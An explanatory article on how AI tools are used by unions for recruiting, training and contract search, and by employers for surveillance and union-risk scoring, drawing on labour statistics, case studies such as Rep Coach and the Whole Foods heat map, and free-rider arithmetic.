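# Can AI tools strengthen labour organizing and collective bargaining?

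## How workers gain bargaining power, and where AI enters

A labour union is an organization of workers who negotiate with their employer as a group. This process, called collective bargaining, aims to produce a collective agreement, a contract that sets pay and conditions for a defined group of jobs (the bargaining unit). Unions, worker cooperatives and advocacy groups have started to use AI for tasks such as training organizers and searching long agreements, which can make it easier for workers to act together. Employers also use AI to detect organizing, prepare for negotiations and do some of their employees' current work. This last use can make it cheaper for an employer to do without those employees.

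In the United States 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, or 14.7 million people, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Union Members* (2026). The rate was 20.1 percent in 1983, when comparable data begin. About a third of public-sector workers are members, against 5.9 percent in the private sector, and in some office industries unions barely exist: 0.8 percent in finance, 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. (A government shutdown wiped out the October 2025 survey, so these are eleven-month averages. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, redid the 2024 figures for union coverage without October and found that the missing month hardly changed the comparison.)

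Many more workers say they want a union than belong to one. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, reports that 43 percent of non-union workers would vote for one, which it calculates to be 56 million people. The estimate comes from a 2023 online survey with 521 non-union respondents, and Poydock was still using it in *Unions are extremely popular* in September 2026. *The rise of the 'union curious'* (Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan, 2024) compares that survey with five others going back to 1977. Outright opposition has fallen a long way since then, but "don't know" has replaced much of it and was the most common answer in three of the four most recent surveys. In a 2017 survey without that option, 48 percent said they would vote for a union and 52 percent against. The Labor Education Program's *The State of the Unions 2025* puts interest in unionizing at 35 to 48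 percent. Even the low end is about six times the private-sector membership rate.

General approval of unions is even higher, at 71 percent in Gallup's August 2026 poll, *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence*. But forming a union is much harder than approving of one.

### The life of a US campaign

A campaign usually starts with a few workers talking to colleagues they trust. They map who works which shift, who gets on with whom, and whose opinion counts. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that this mapping takes numerous one-on-one conversations. Organizers distinguish such work from mobilizing, which means calling into action people who already agree. Organizing means building relationships among workers, including uncommitted ones, until they can act together. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (Reiber, Chator and colleagues,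 2026) takes this distinction from Jane McAlevey, a union organizer and scholar. The distinction matters for software because a mass text message mobilizes people very well but may not build any of those relationships.

Supporters then sign cards. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs private-sector union elections, requires support from at least 30 percent of employees before it will hold an election, according to its *Conduct Elections*. Ahlquist and colleagues point out that in practice most organizers won't go public until about 70 percent have signed, because negotiating and striking both require a large majority of active supporters.

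An employer can recognize the union voluntarily based on the cards. Otherwise the Board holds an election, decided by a majority of the votes cast. Unions win most of these elections. The NLRB's *Election Report for Cases Closed* (2026) shows that they won 76.5 percent of the 116 elections on petitions for a new union that closed in June 2026. But those elections covered only 7,802 eligible workers, about 67 each, and unions tend to file where they expect to win. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counts 142,000 workers voting in union elections in 2024 and 59,000 fewer in 2025, or roughly 83,000. In 2025, 130 million workers had no union representation. Most workers who want a union but don't have one never get to vote on it.

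A third, disputed route is a Board order to bargain without an election win. Under an older test, the Board could issue one only after serious violations that ruled out a fair second election. A 2023 decision involving the building-materials company Cemex made these orders much easier to issue. A single unfair labour practice during a campaign can now put the employer at risk of one, according to the law firm Genova Burns in *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure* (2026). Federal courts have split over the new test. The Sixth Circuit rejected it in March 2026, while the Supreme Court declined to review a Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld the order against Cemex itself, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* predicted that the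 Board would overturn the rule once it had a third Republican member. The Senate has since confirmed one, as Law360 reported in *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, so a campaign that starts now can't count on the Cemex rule.

Once a union wins recognition, the employer must bargain in good faith but does not have to agree to a contract. First contracts take 463 days on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House of Representatives passed 230 to 193 in June 2026 and sent to the Senate, would set deadlines. According to Bricker's *The 90 Day Labor Contract Rule*, bargaining would start within 10 days of certification, federal mediators would step in if there were no agreement after 90 days, and arbitration would follow if another 30 days of mediation failed.

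Members vote on the finished agreement. According to Museums Moving Forward, a group concerned with museum workplaces, agreements typically run for one to five years, and later rounds of bargaining go faster because there is less new text to negotiate. To enforce the agreement, a steward, a worker who represents colleagues to management on the union's behalf, can file a grievance, which is a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision. Most US agreements bar strikes until they expire, so the threat of a strike carries the most weight at renewal.

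### Britain and continental Europe

British workers can join a union, and bring a union representative to a disciplinary or grievance hearing, whether or not their employer recognizes the union. Recognition for bargaining is usually voluntary. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order recognition with or without a ballot. The Employment Rights Act 2025 makes the tests for this easier to meet. The larger difference from the US is that a British collective agreement is normally not enforceable in court as a deal between union and employer. Its terms bind because they become part of each worker's employment contract, so a dispute over pay may become a worker's personal claim in an employment tribunal.

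In much of continental Europe, unions and employers' associations negotiate agreements for whole industries, and some governments extend these agreements to firms that didn't sign them. In France, about one worker in ten belongs to a union, yet collective agreements cover nearly all workers. An employer in such a system gains much less by keeping the union out of one site, because the industry's pay floor applies there anyway. US employers have strong reasons to watch for early signs of organizing largely because unions there bargain one workplace at a time.

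### Why workers wait for each other

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who all want the same thing may fail to act for it. Suppose a collective agreement would raise pay by $2,000 a year for each of the 100 workers in a warehouse (all numbers here are invented). Helping the campaign takes up time worth about $300 per worker and carries a 5 percent risk of illegal dismissal. Dismissal would cost a worker $10,000, so the risk adds an average of $500, bringing the total to $800. If all 100 help and the campaign wins, each worker comes out $1,200 ahead on average in the first year.

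Suppose one worker is deciding whether to help, and each helper adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. Helping raises her own expected pay by 1 percent of $2,000, or $20, and costs her $800. She gets the raise anyway if the others win without her, so she waits, and the other 99 workers reason the same way. But her help would have been worth $20 to each of the 100 workers, or $2,000 in total, which is two and a half times its cost. In a shop of five workers, each helper would add 20 points and gain $400, which is still less than the $800 cost but much closer to it. Olson expected small groups to manage better than large ones.

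This is the free-rider problem, and it returns after the campaign has won, when the union needs dues. Olson's remedy was to offer members something non-members can't have, or to make joining compulsory. US law mostly rules out compulsion. The Economic Policy Institute explains that everyone in a bargaining unit gets the full benefit of the agreement, no worker can be legally forced to join, and 26 states forbid agreements that require non-members to pay towards representation costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1.8 million workers who are covered by a union agreement but report no union affiliation, about one in nine of all workers represented by unions. Some of them pay a fee, so the number of true free riders is lower.

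Many large workplaces have unions, though Olson's arithmetic, taken literally, predicts almost none. Workers also care about their colleagues, and they are braver when they see others sign. Suppose the warehouse worker values each dollar that goes to a colleague at 30 cents. Her help is then worth about $614 to her, which is still less than $800, but close enough that a modest change in the cost or the risk will decide whether she joins. Grievances on the job also make workers more likely to support a union. In a 2022 survey of five low-wage industries, Ahlquist and colleagues estimated that workers with four recent problems at work had a 60 percent chance of voting for a union, compared with 30 percent for those with none.

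The $800 is what economists would call a collective-action cost, meaning the time, money and personal risk it takes to get a group to act together. This is the part of the problem an AI tool could plausibly reduce.

### Power from association and power from position

Acting together gives workers bargaining power only if it matters to the employer. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in a 2000 article on class compromise, separated two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from forming organizations such as unions, while structural, or positional, power comes from where workers sit in the economy. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divided positional power into two kinds. Workers have the first when their skills are scarce or jobs are plentiful, and the second when stopping their own work would disrupt much of the work around them. A few car workers, for example, could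 halt a whole assembly line. A few textile workers could do less damage, and Silver argued that they had to make up for it with stronger organization.

The two sources together produce what negotiators call leverage, which is the loss one side can impose on the other by refusing to agree, compared with its own loss. Leverage depends largely on each side's fallback, or what it still earns while there is no agreement, and bargaining theory expresses this as a formula. A union can sign up 95 percent of a warehouse's workers and still have little leverage if the employer can keep the parcels moving without them. A specialist whom nobody can replace may do well without a union.

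### What AI changes

Most of the AI tools that unions use run on a language model. Developers train the model to predict the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. It can draft a leaflet, summarize a long document or sort a thousand survey comments by topic. But on its own it doesn't look anything up, so if a nurse asks about overtime at her hospital, it may produce a plausible clause that isn't in the hospital's collective agreement.

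Retrieval deals with part of that. Software splits a chosen set of documents, such as every agreement a union has signed, into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and sends them to the model with the question. The model answers from those passages and can cite the clause so that a steward can check the answer. This goes wrong when the search misses the relevant passage, such as an amendment in a separate letter, or when the model misinterprets what the search found.

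In the warehouse example, tools like these can reduce the $300 cost of a worker's time. If they cut it to $100, her total cost falls to $600, and the worker who values her help at $614 joins. But her employer can also buy software. If better monitoring raises her risk of dismissal from 5 to 8 percent, her total cost rises to $900 even with the time savings, and she doesn't join.

Positional power also affects her decision. Suppose AI can do part of the warehouse's work, so that a strike hurts the employer less and the union can win a raise of only $1,200. Her help is now worth about $368 to her, so she stays out even at the lower cost of $600. A loss of positional power can therefore undo some of the gains from cheaper association, apart from its effect on a strike. Only evidence from real workplaces can show how these gains and losses compare.

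Earlier digital tools give reason for caution about how much workers will gain from AI. In 2008 UNISON, one of Britain's largest unions, set up "virtual branches" online. Its local branches put a lot of work into them, but participation barely changed, and some branches dropped out because of the cost. Reiber and colleagues, who recount the episode in their study of digital organizing, blame the project's top-down design and conclude that digital technology has so far not revived a labour movement. They also describe how chat apps helped a union campaign spread at Starbucks. Baristas in Buffalo, New York, voted 19 to 8 for a union in December 2021, and workers at hundreds of other stores, with no shared workplace to meet in, then petitioned for their own. Reiber, Kim and colleagues also documented the use of workplace technology against unions at Starbucks, Amazon and Boston University.

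## Recruiting workers and training organizers

Recruiting is mostly talking to people one at a time. Suppose organizers at a hospital want three conversations with each of 600 workers, and each conversation takes 45 minutes, including preparation and notes (these numbers are invented too). If AI tools save 15 minutes of preparation and notes each time, the total falls from 1,350 hours to 900. Nearly all of the remaining time is conversation, which better software for preparation and notes can't reduce much. Twenty volunteers who each give three hours a week would still finish in 15 weeks instead of 22 or 23, which helps because the employer has less time to respond.

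### Mapping the workplace

A campaign needs a list of who works where and on which shift, but organizers often start with messy lists. A language model can merge duplicate names, make job titles consistent and show that, say, the night shift in one building has almost no members. TUC Digital Lab's *How are unions using AI?* describes a workshop run by the technology team of the Trades Union Congress, the federation to which most British unions belong. Participants thought spotting patterns in membership density was among the uses of AI that looked both valuable and achievable. The account also warns that AI can't make up for badly kept records.

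A membership list doesn't show whom people trust. In *No Shortcuts* (2016), Jane McAlevey told organizers to look for the workers whom colleagues already follow, who often aren't the union's keenest supporters. *Fast Food Shutdown* (Cant and Woodcock, 2020) describes a campaign that started from such ties at a large Wetherspoon pub in Brighton. In late 2017, workers there were angry about unreliable shifts. A small group turned their informal network into the basis for collective action, and contacted the bakers' union while still having their first discussions with colleagues. An outside organizer with a complete staff list would still have had to ask around to find that network.

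Software can give organizers some clues about workers' concerns and who might lead them. Flanagan and Walker (2021), in *How can trade unions use Artificial Intelligence to build power?*, studied WorkIt, a chatbot that answered workers' text messages about their rights and referred questions to a person when it couldn't match them to an answer with enough certainty. Australia's United Workers Union used it in casinos, home care and hospitality. Organizers could learn from the questions what was bothering workers before visiting a site, and one official said the questions also helped to identify activists and potential leaders. But a worker who asks a lot of questions may be worried or well informed without having influence over colleagues, so organizers still have to check who has that influence.

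WorkIt ran on commercial customer-service software designed to minimize human contact, so the union had to reprogram it to open conversations about who makes the rules at work. The union also asked workplace delegates to write the answers. Flanagan and Walker report that new leaders emerged from this work, which suggests that some of the benefit came from building the tool together.

### Practising the conversation

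UNISON's *Comms Guide 2025* (2025) recommends structuring recruitment conversations as "Anger-Hope-Action". The organizer lets the worker talk about what is wrong, gives them reason to hope that people acting together could change it, and helps them take a concrete first step. AI can help an organizer prepare by summarizing earlier notes or drafting opening questions, and it can translate for a worker who speaks another language.

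Union staff tried some of this at a TUC Digital Lab workshop in March 2024. The group working on migrant workers liked the translation, but the experts in the group noticed that ChatGPT gave convincing but made-up suggestions when it lacked the relevant information. Another group asked for a plan to organize a large online retailer. Many of the ideas were sound, but some of the supporting evidence looked invented to the experienced organizer running the test. Models have improved a lot since then, but the people who most need help with a plan are still the least likely to notice a mistake in it.

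Using AI to rehearse recruitment conversations carries less of this risk, and unions have documented this use best. Union reps (the usual British term for stewards) may wait a long time after a training course before they try to recruit anyone. TUC Digital Lab's *Augmenting union education with AI* describes how PCS, a civil servants' union, tried to fill that gap with a practice chatbot. The idea came from electoral politics. According to Campaign Lab's *Rep Coach*, volunteers at one of the network's hack days had built a bot to prepare first-time canvassers for doorstep conversations. Campaign Lab and Poteris, a software consultancy, then adapted it for union reps as Rep Coach.

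The developers began by talking to PCS's education and organizing officials. They also sat in on a course where reps heard a presentation on recruitment and then role-played it, which especially helped them design the feedback. They used PCS training materials and broader demographic profiles to write two kinds of instructions for an OpenAI language model. A persona prompt has the model play a particular colleague, such as a part-time clerk who thinks the dues are too high. A feedback prompt has the model assess the rep's side of the conversation against the aims of the course. The developers kept rewriting both until the results seemed realistic. They covered only one situation, recruiting a new member, because each additional one would have needed more research.

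They also considered what would happen when the model made a mistake. A chatbot that gives advice in the union's name can mislead a member who needs help. Rep Coach plays a fictional colleague for reps who know they are practising, so an odd reply does little harm.

Nine PCS reps tested the prototype in individual interviews, all but one of them online. The interviewers followed a script, and offered evening and weekend slots and a small shopping voucher to reach more than the keenest volunteers. All nine reps saw value in the tool as an addition to training courses, and most said they would find it useful themselves. One experienced rep said, "I wish I'd had it as a new rep." Another, who described having "social hurdles to get over", wanted somewhere to turn after a course ended. The reps found the personas believable, although typing out a conversation in long messages felt artificial: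 "It did seem like it was natural things that people would say." Several wanted additional features, including negotiation practice and a way to track their scores over time.

This is decent evidence that reps would use Rep Coach, but not that it helps them recruit anyone. Nobody compared these reps with others who had only taken the course, or counted how many conversations they later had or how many colleagues joined. The feedback measures how closely a rep follows the union's approach, so a rising score would show only that the rep had learned the approach. Typing also gives no practice at reading a face or leaving a silence (the TUC lists a voice version as a possible next step).

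A large union could feasibly run a proper test by giving Rep Coach to a random half of the reps finishing a course, then counting sign-ups. Suppose reps without it recruit 20 percent of the people they talk to, and practice with it would raise that to 25 percent. The trial would need roughly 1,100 conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because one rep's conversations tend to resemble each other. The March 2026 entry *Rep Coach* in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a public directory, lists the tool as active and "now used by a union in their training programmes". That wording appears to be the developers' own, and the entry gives no recruitment figures.

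### Could AI do the persuading?

The 900 hours would shrink a lot if software could also hold the conversations, and recent experiments show that AI is very good at changing what people say they believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI and human persuaders in text conversations about a political stance. It compared participants' agreement with the stance to that of people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers in Britain, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who had received coaching. All had a financial incentive to perform well, and AI beat even the experts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) also compared language models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

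Two other studies come closer to labour questions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment with 12,988 participants, some of whom considered whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025), researchers showed gig workers counterarguments to common myths about their work, and many of the workers said they had learned something.

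None of these experiments measured whether anyone joined a union, and no published experiment seems to have done so. I expect much smaller effects on joining than on opinions. People lose nothing by agreeing with a statement in a paid survey, but helping the campaign would have cost the warehouse worker in the earlier example $800. She already wanted the raise, and a better argument for unions wouldn't make her own help matter more. A colleague who says "I've signed, and so has everyone on my shift" gives her evidence of what others will do, and can promise to stand by her afterwards. A chatbot can pass on that evidence, if she trusts it, but it can't make the same promise because it has no job to risk.

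Persuasion could matter more for the many workers who answer "don't know" when surveyed about how they would vote, and a union could test this fairly cheaply.

### Keeping track and following up

After each conversation, organizers record what the worker cares about, how firmly they support the union and what they agreed to do next. AI can turn rough notes into a consistent record, list everyone who promised to sign a card but hasn't, and draft reminders. In *Community Union is bringing AI's benefits to the nation's workers*, published on Google's own site about a Google product, Roy Rickhuss, general secretary of the British union Community, writes that automatic note-taking in meetings lets him concentrate on the conversation. A worker who is nervous about being seen with an organizer may say much less if the conversation is recorded, so dictating notes afterwards is probably safer.

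A worker who says "maybe" may be politely refusing. Organizers find out by asking for something small and public, such as a signature on a petition that the manager will see, because they can't tell from any record.

Quick follow-up matters most when a worker has approached the union first. Organise Now, a British project that the bakers' union helped launch in September 2022, promised such workers a call from a volunteer within 72 hours, followed by regular calls from a coach. Labour Outlook's *Organise Now! Helping people to find power in their workplace* (2022) reports that more than a hundred volunteers signed up as coaches in the first weeks. The founders copied the model from the Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee (EWOC), which a US union and the Democratic Socialists of America set up during the pandemic.

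Organise Now later added a chatbot in the form of a digital Sarah Woolley, the general secretary of the bakers' union. According to Morning Star's *New AI 'general secretary' to help workers organise into unions*, it gave basic information on organizing around common problems at work and referred people to the human coaches for anything more. The train drivers' union Aslef and the National Union of Students backed it. It probably launched in 2023, since Woolley said unions had lost 200,000 members "last year", and that loss occurred in 2022.

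It is unclear what became of the chatbot. Organise Now's review of its first year, published in the Morning Star in autumn 2023, described its coaches, workshops and organizing guide but didn't mention the chatbot, though the review may have come before the launch. In July 2026, two of the project's original backers, Fowler and Poole (2026), discussed their current work at length in *Interview with Strike Map* but mentioned neither Organise Now nor its chatbot. These omissions don't prove that the chatbot closed, but its backers don't seem to have published any figures on how many workers used it or went on to organize, so it is not evidence that chatbots recruit workers.

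### What happens in the group chat

Workers who have agreed to help usually end up in a group chat. In early 2025, Reiber and colleagues interviewed 17 workers from six US unions about organizing with tools such as Discord, WhatsApp and Slack. The chats extended the unions' reach. At one food and entertainment business, kitchen staff got to know customer-facing colleagues they had hardly met, largely by sharing jokes. At a mostly remote technology company, organizers announced contract breaches on the union's Slack, and one of them said this tripled the number of people in organizing discussions. But some workers never downloaded the right app and so missed much of what was going on.

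Most of the workers also found the chats overwhelming, as someone could miss a hundred messages in an hour. Less active members tended to stop taking part, while the most active moved to smaller groups. A language model seems well suited to help, since it could summarize those hundred messages in a few lines, but this would mean giving the union's private discussions to a software supplier.

A summary wouldn't help much with trust, though. An experienced organizer told the researchers that a good conversation includes silences, and that it is hard to wait through one when you can't see the other person. A worker said an attempt to recruit them over Slack felt "kind of icky". Another organizer invited colleagues for coffee or a video game to get them talking about their working conditions away from work platforms.

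It also would not solve the difficulty of reaching agreement, which came up in almost every interview. People could post their opinions without reading anyone else's, and arguments turned nasty. At the food and entertainment business, every interviewee had left the union's Discord. A graduate worker objected to colleagues who wanted to make decisions by clicking a link, because she thought members form a collective will by talking a question through. Automatic summaries might worsen the problem by making it even easier to vote without listening to other members.

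The chats shifted some control from union staff to members. Workers ran the Discord and Slack servers, and one bargaining committee kept a channel where its five members could talk without the union's lawyer and organizers. Staff and workers ran the WhatsApp and Signal chats together, with little friction. But all of these unions were already heavily worker-led, and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts. A union whose staff run everything might instead use the same apps to send announcements. Chats can also put workers' jobs at risk, as workers at the technology company reported layoffs over posts in the union's Slack.

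### UNISON's virtual branches

Unions have had high hopes for cheap communication before. *Will Unionism Prosper in Cyberspace?* (Diamond and Freeman, 2002) argued that the web's low costs would let unions attract members and build "virtual minority unions" at firms that didn't recognize them. UNISON's government-funded virtual branches were a serious attempt to act on similar hopes, but they achieved little, according to the union's own figures.

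UNISON (2010) set up websites with discussion forums for 12 branches with a total of 24,000 members. The share of survey respondents who had been to a union meeting in the past year rose from 12 percent before the launch to 14 percent afterwards. UNISON reported a rise in participation to 20 percent by also counting the 6 percent who had visited the website without attending a meeting. Only 8 percent of members returned the second survey, and they were probably more involved than the rest, so even these figures may overstate the project's success.

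Just a quarter of respondents knew the websites existed. About one member in 200 (116 people) posted a message in the forums, which were supposed to let members shape branch decisions. Most people who used the sites were already active in the union. Among the most involved members, 21 percent visited, compared with under 2 percent of those who had never done anything with the union. The branches saved about £11,000 on printing and postage, but UNISON couldn't show any effect on recruitment.

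In *E‐Communications*, Kerr and Waddington (2014) judged the same 12 branches more favourably and credited the websites with contributing to union renewal. Kerr had sponsored the project at UNISON. Reiber and colleagues interpreted the article more pessimistically, and the survey figures support their interpretation.

Of the UNISON members who knew about those websites but didn't use them, 35 percent preferred to deal with someone face to face, and members with a question mostly kept phoning or emailing the branch secretary. A modern chatbot would be far more useful than the websites and could message members on their phones, but it might not change that preference.

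### McAlevey and Blanc

This fits McAlevey's view that a union's power comes from relationships among workers strong enough to survive a fight with the employer, and that building those relationships takes patient, in-person work. When paid staff do too much of that work, members form ties with the staff and fewer with each other.

In *We Are the Union*, the labour scholar Eric Blanc replies that this kind of organizing can't reach enough people if it depends on full-time staff. Workers no longer live and socialize around one big factory, as many did in the 1930s. He wants workers to train and support each other, using video calls and chat apps to connect across distances. *The Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee* (Blanc 2024) presents EWOC as a working model, in which volunteer organizers and digital tools lower the cost of unionizing.

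The two are closer than they first appear, because Blanc also relies on conversations between colleagues and mainly disagrees about how many paid organizers a campaign needs. Reiber and colleagues partly support him. They found that digital tools gave workers more control, but even the two interviewees who were most enthusiastic about the tools said that one-on-one conversations work best.

The hospital example suggests why Blanc's argument matters more for recruiting than any time saved on notes. With AI help, 20 volunteers needed 15 weeks. Sixty volunteers would finish in seven and a half weeks without AI, and in five with it. Most of the extra 40 would be new to organizing and nervous about it, so AI may help a campaign like this most by preparing them for their first conversation.

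## How employers detect and resist organizing

Even if sixty volunteers finish their conversations in five weeks, the employer has that long to notice and react. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, surveyed union organizers and found that employers used surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. In 2021, the figure was 36 percent where the employer ran an anti-union campaign. These figures come from her 2022 testimony to Congress, as cited by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji in *Who's Got the Power?*, a July 2026 paper from two groups that campaign for privacy and workers' rights. The paper describes the figures as electronic surveillance in one place and simply as surveillance in another, so they could include supervisors watching workers in person. Organizers can also report only the monitoring they found out about, so the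 true figures are probably higher. Some of the rise may have occurred because organizers learned what to look for.

### Four tactics at three employers

*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, by Reiber and colleagues, draws on 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including news reports, Labor Board filings, leaked company memos and organizers' accounts. The researchers looked for cases where technology helped the employer resist the union and sorted them into four tactics.

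| Tactic | Meaning | Amazon (58 documents) | Starbucks (54) | Boston University (30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | Tracking workers, or inferring what they are likely to do | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Spacing | Using technology, or rules about it, to keep workers from communicating | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Screaming | Flooding workers with anti-union messages through digital channels | 10 | 8 | 6 |
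| Scabbing | Using software to help replace union labour | 9 | 5 | 5 |

These counts can't show how common the tactics are among US employers. The researchers chose the three cases because reporters had already found that technology played a large part in them, and they left out documents that only repeated familiar stories about Amazon and Starbucks. They dropped a fifth tactic, stalling, because it appeared clearly only at Amazon. They also didn't search for employers' statements and chose not to weigh the ones they came across. The first author helped organize the union at Boston University and wrote or is quoted in some of the documents on that campaign. The paper discloses all of this. It provides good evidence that employers used these tactics, but weaker evidence about why they did.

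When workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, started a union drive in 2020, the company displayed warnings about signing union cards on large screens. It also sent workers anti-union messages by email, text and A to Z, an app they need for their jobs. One worker remembered getting them in the middle of the night. At Amazon warehouses more generally, workers said that managers used cameras and software to move suspected organizers away from their colleagues. Amazon was using an AI camera system to enforce distancing during the pandemic, so it also had a health reason for keeping people apart. The Bessemer workers voted against the union in 2021, by 1,798 to 738.

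Starbucks monitored organizing mostly online. According to Labor Board documents, the company's media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on posts about the union. Starbucks sent mass texts against unionizing, and introduced credit-card tips only at stores without a union. After one Seattle store petitioned for an election, the company moved workers among three shops, which mixed union supporters with people who hadn't organized. The Board found that Starbucks had closed 23 stores to counter organizing. Starbucks denies that the closures were related to the union.

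Boston University refused to give the graduate workers' union the contact details that the Board requires employers to hand over, while its provost's office emailed arguments against the union to the whole community. When the graduate workers went on strike in 2024, the university required those still working to say so in a weekly online form before it would pay them. The forms gave administrators a weekly count of strikers in every department, while the union had trouble keeping accurate records of its own.

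The tactics reinforce each other. Workers who can't talk on the job move their conversations online, where the employer can monitor them more easily. Workers who rarely hear from union colleagues depend more on what the employer tells them. Scabbing matters mostly during a strike, such as when Amazon reroutes orders to another warehouse.

Hardly any of this required AI. Push notifications, scheduling software and online forms are ordinary office technology that employers already have when a campaign begins. AI and statistical prediction matter most for surveillance, where they could help employers find a campaign before the organizers announce it.

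### How a union-risk score is built

A union-risk score estimates how likely a site, team or person is to organize. Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, rated all 510 of its stores on a "heat map", according to documents Business Insider obtained in April 2020. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, the ratings combined more than two dozen metrics, grouped into external risks, store risks and "team member sentiment". The metrics included staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human-resources tip line and local poverty. The Verge (2020) lists some of the external risks, including the number of union members in the area, the distance to the nearest union, and charges filed with the Labor Board. According to a statement on the map, it was "designed to identify stores at risk of unionisation".

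An analyst can combine such different measures by putting each one on a common scale, multiplying it by a weight and adding the results. Suppose turnover counts for half of the score, tip-line calls for 30 percent and closeness to a union office for 20 percent (Whole Foods' actual weights aren't public). A city store that rates 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 on these measures scores 4 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. A suburban store that rates 4, 2 and 5 scores 3.6, so the company sends its labour-relations staff to the city store first.

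The weights can come from human judgement or from a statistical model fitted to past campaigns. Such a model needs many campaigns to learn from, and few Whole Foods stores had ever held a union election. Aaron Crews, then head of data analytics at Littler Mendelson, a large law firm that represents employers, was working on a similar tool in 2020. He doubted that anyone had enough good data yet, according to OneZero's *Companies Are Using Employee Survey Data to Predict — and Squash — Union Organizing*. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the Whole Foods scores predicted what the stores' workers later did.

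In 2020 Perceptyx, a company that runs employee surveys, offered a "union vulnerability index" that drew on 12 million survey responses from earlier clients, as well as outside research. The index used answers to statements such as "My manager treats employees with respect" and "I am paid fairly for my contribution to the company", so the survey didn't have to mention unions. A client could sort its workforce by department, age, manager or location and see what percentage of each group was likely to favour a union. It could also see which answers were driving the result.

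It is less clear whether Perceptyx scored individuals. HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* (2021) reports that it scored each employee, and Frerick and colleagues also describe such tools as predicting which individuals will organize. But the Perceptyx manager whom OneZero interviewed talked only about groups, giving the example of one in which 20 percent were "at risk of unionization". He said the company typically took in hundreds of data points on every employee who completed a survey, so it may have been able to score individuals.

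Consultants can score individual workers by hand. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained a spreadsheet from a 2019 campaign at two hospitals near Seattle, where IRI Consultants was among the firms working for the employer. It covered 83 workers and recorded their personality, ethnicity, family, finances, health and discipline, along with their comments in mandatory anti-union meetings. One entry described a worker as a "follower" and "a single mother" whose rent had gone up. The consultants rated each worker from one (actively recruiting for the union) to five (actively campaigning against it) and suggested arguments that might win over undecided workers, such as the cost of dues.

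The ratings put 58 percent of the workers, or about 48 of the 83, on the union's side. The union won despite how much the employer knew about the workers, and Motherboard concluded that the forecast was correct. But it also reported that the workers voted "overwhelmingly" for the union, which suggests that the consultants misjudged quite a few of them.

Union organizers also rate their colleagues' support and map who influences whom, as described in the previous section. Jane McAlevey, who had helped hospital workers in Philadelphia win against an employer that hired IRI, told Motherboard that the union's mapping differs because workers consent to it and volunteer their own connections. Unlike organizers, employers also control the pay and discipline of the people they rate.

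### What is known about current use

The most detailed evidence on risk scores is from 2019 and 2020, before modern language models, but the practice of keeping files on workers continued after that. In 2023, a hospital in Helena, Montana, ended its contract with a union consultant after staff found a leaked document containing organizing nurses' disciplinary records, financial information and details about their relatives (Montana Public Radio, *Leak targets nurses involved in union organizing at St. Peter's Health*, 2023).

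The newer cases involving AI are less clear. Frerick and colleagues list Walmart, Delta, Chevron, Starbucks and several other companies that, according to a 2024 CNBC report, used an AI tool to gauge the mood of employees' messages. The supplier also had a separate tool that could identify the people behind anonymized results. The companies therefore had the means to look for organizers, but the list includes no case of them doing so. In two entries from 2026, workers or their unions accuse Rockstar Games of infiltrating private Discord groups and the New York Times of secretly using AI to monitor staff performance.

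Other claims about the industry are inferences. Frerick and colleagues think consultants very likely buy personal data from data brokers, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a definite connection. A leaked Amazon memo, described in an article carried by Rutgers, contained a request for money and staff for software to map about 40 data sets, including "Presence of Local Union Chapters and Alt Labor Groups". The memo proves that somebody at Amazon wanted such a system. Reiber and colleagues suggest that Amazon could respond to a high score by speeding up turnover or briefly improving conditions at a store.

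Perceptyx's 2020 index worked largely from answers to standard statements. Language models have since made it much cheaper for employers to read every free-text comment in a survey and sort the comments by complaint, as a union might do with its own surveys. An employer could easily add "mentions a union" to the categories. No public document seems to show an employer doing so, but this would be hard for outsiders to discover.

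Georgetown Law's *Whole Worker Surveillance* (2026) is based on surveys and interviews with Whole Foods workers across the country between 2024 and 2026. The workers described how surveillance and Amazon's management software had affected their relationships with colleagues and their ability to imagine organizing. Their accounts are evidence about the effects of monitoring in general and don't establish whether Whole Foods still uses the heat map.

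It is also hard to tell how often early detection stops a campaign. When it does, the workers never file a petition, so the campaign doesn't appear in the Labor Board's statistics. Unions win a high share of the elections that take place, but many other campaigns may have ended before reaching one.

### Identifying people and ranking sites

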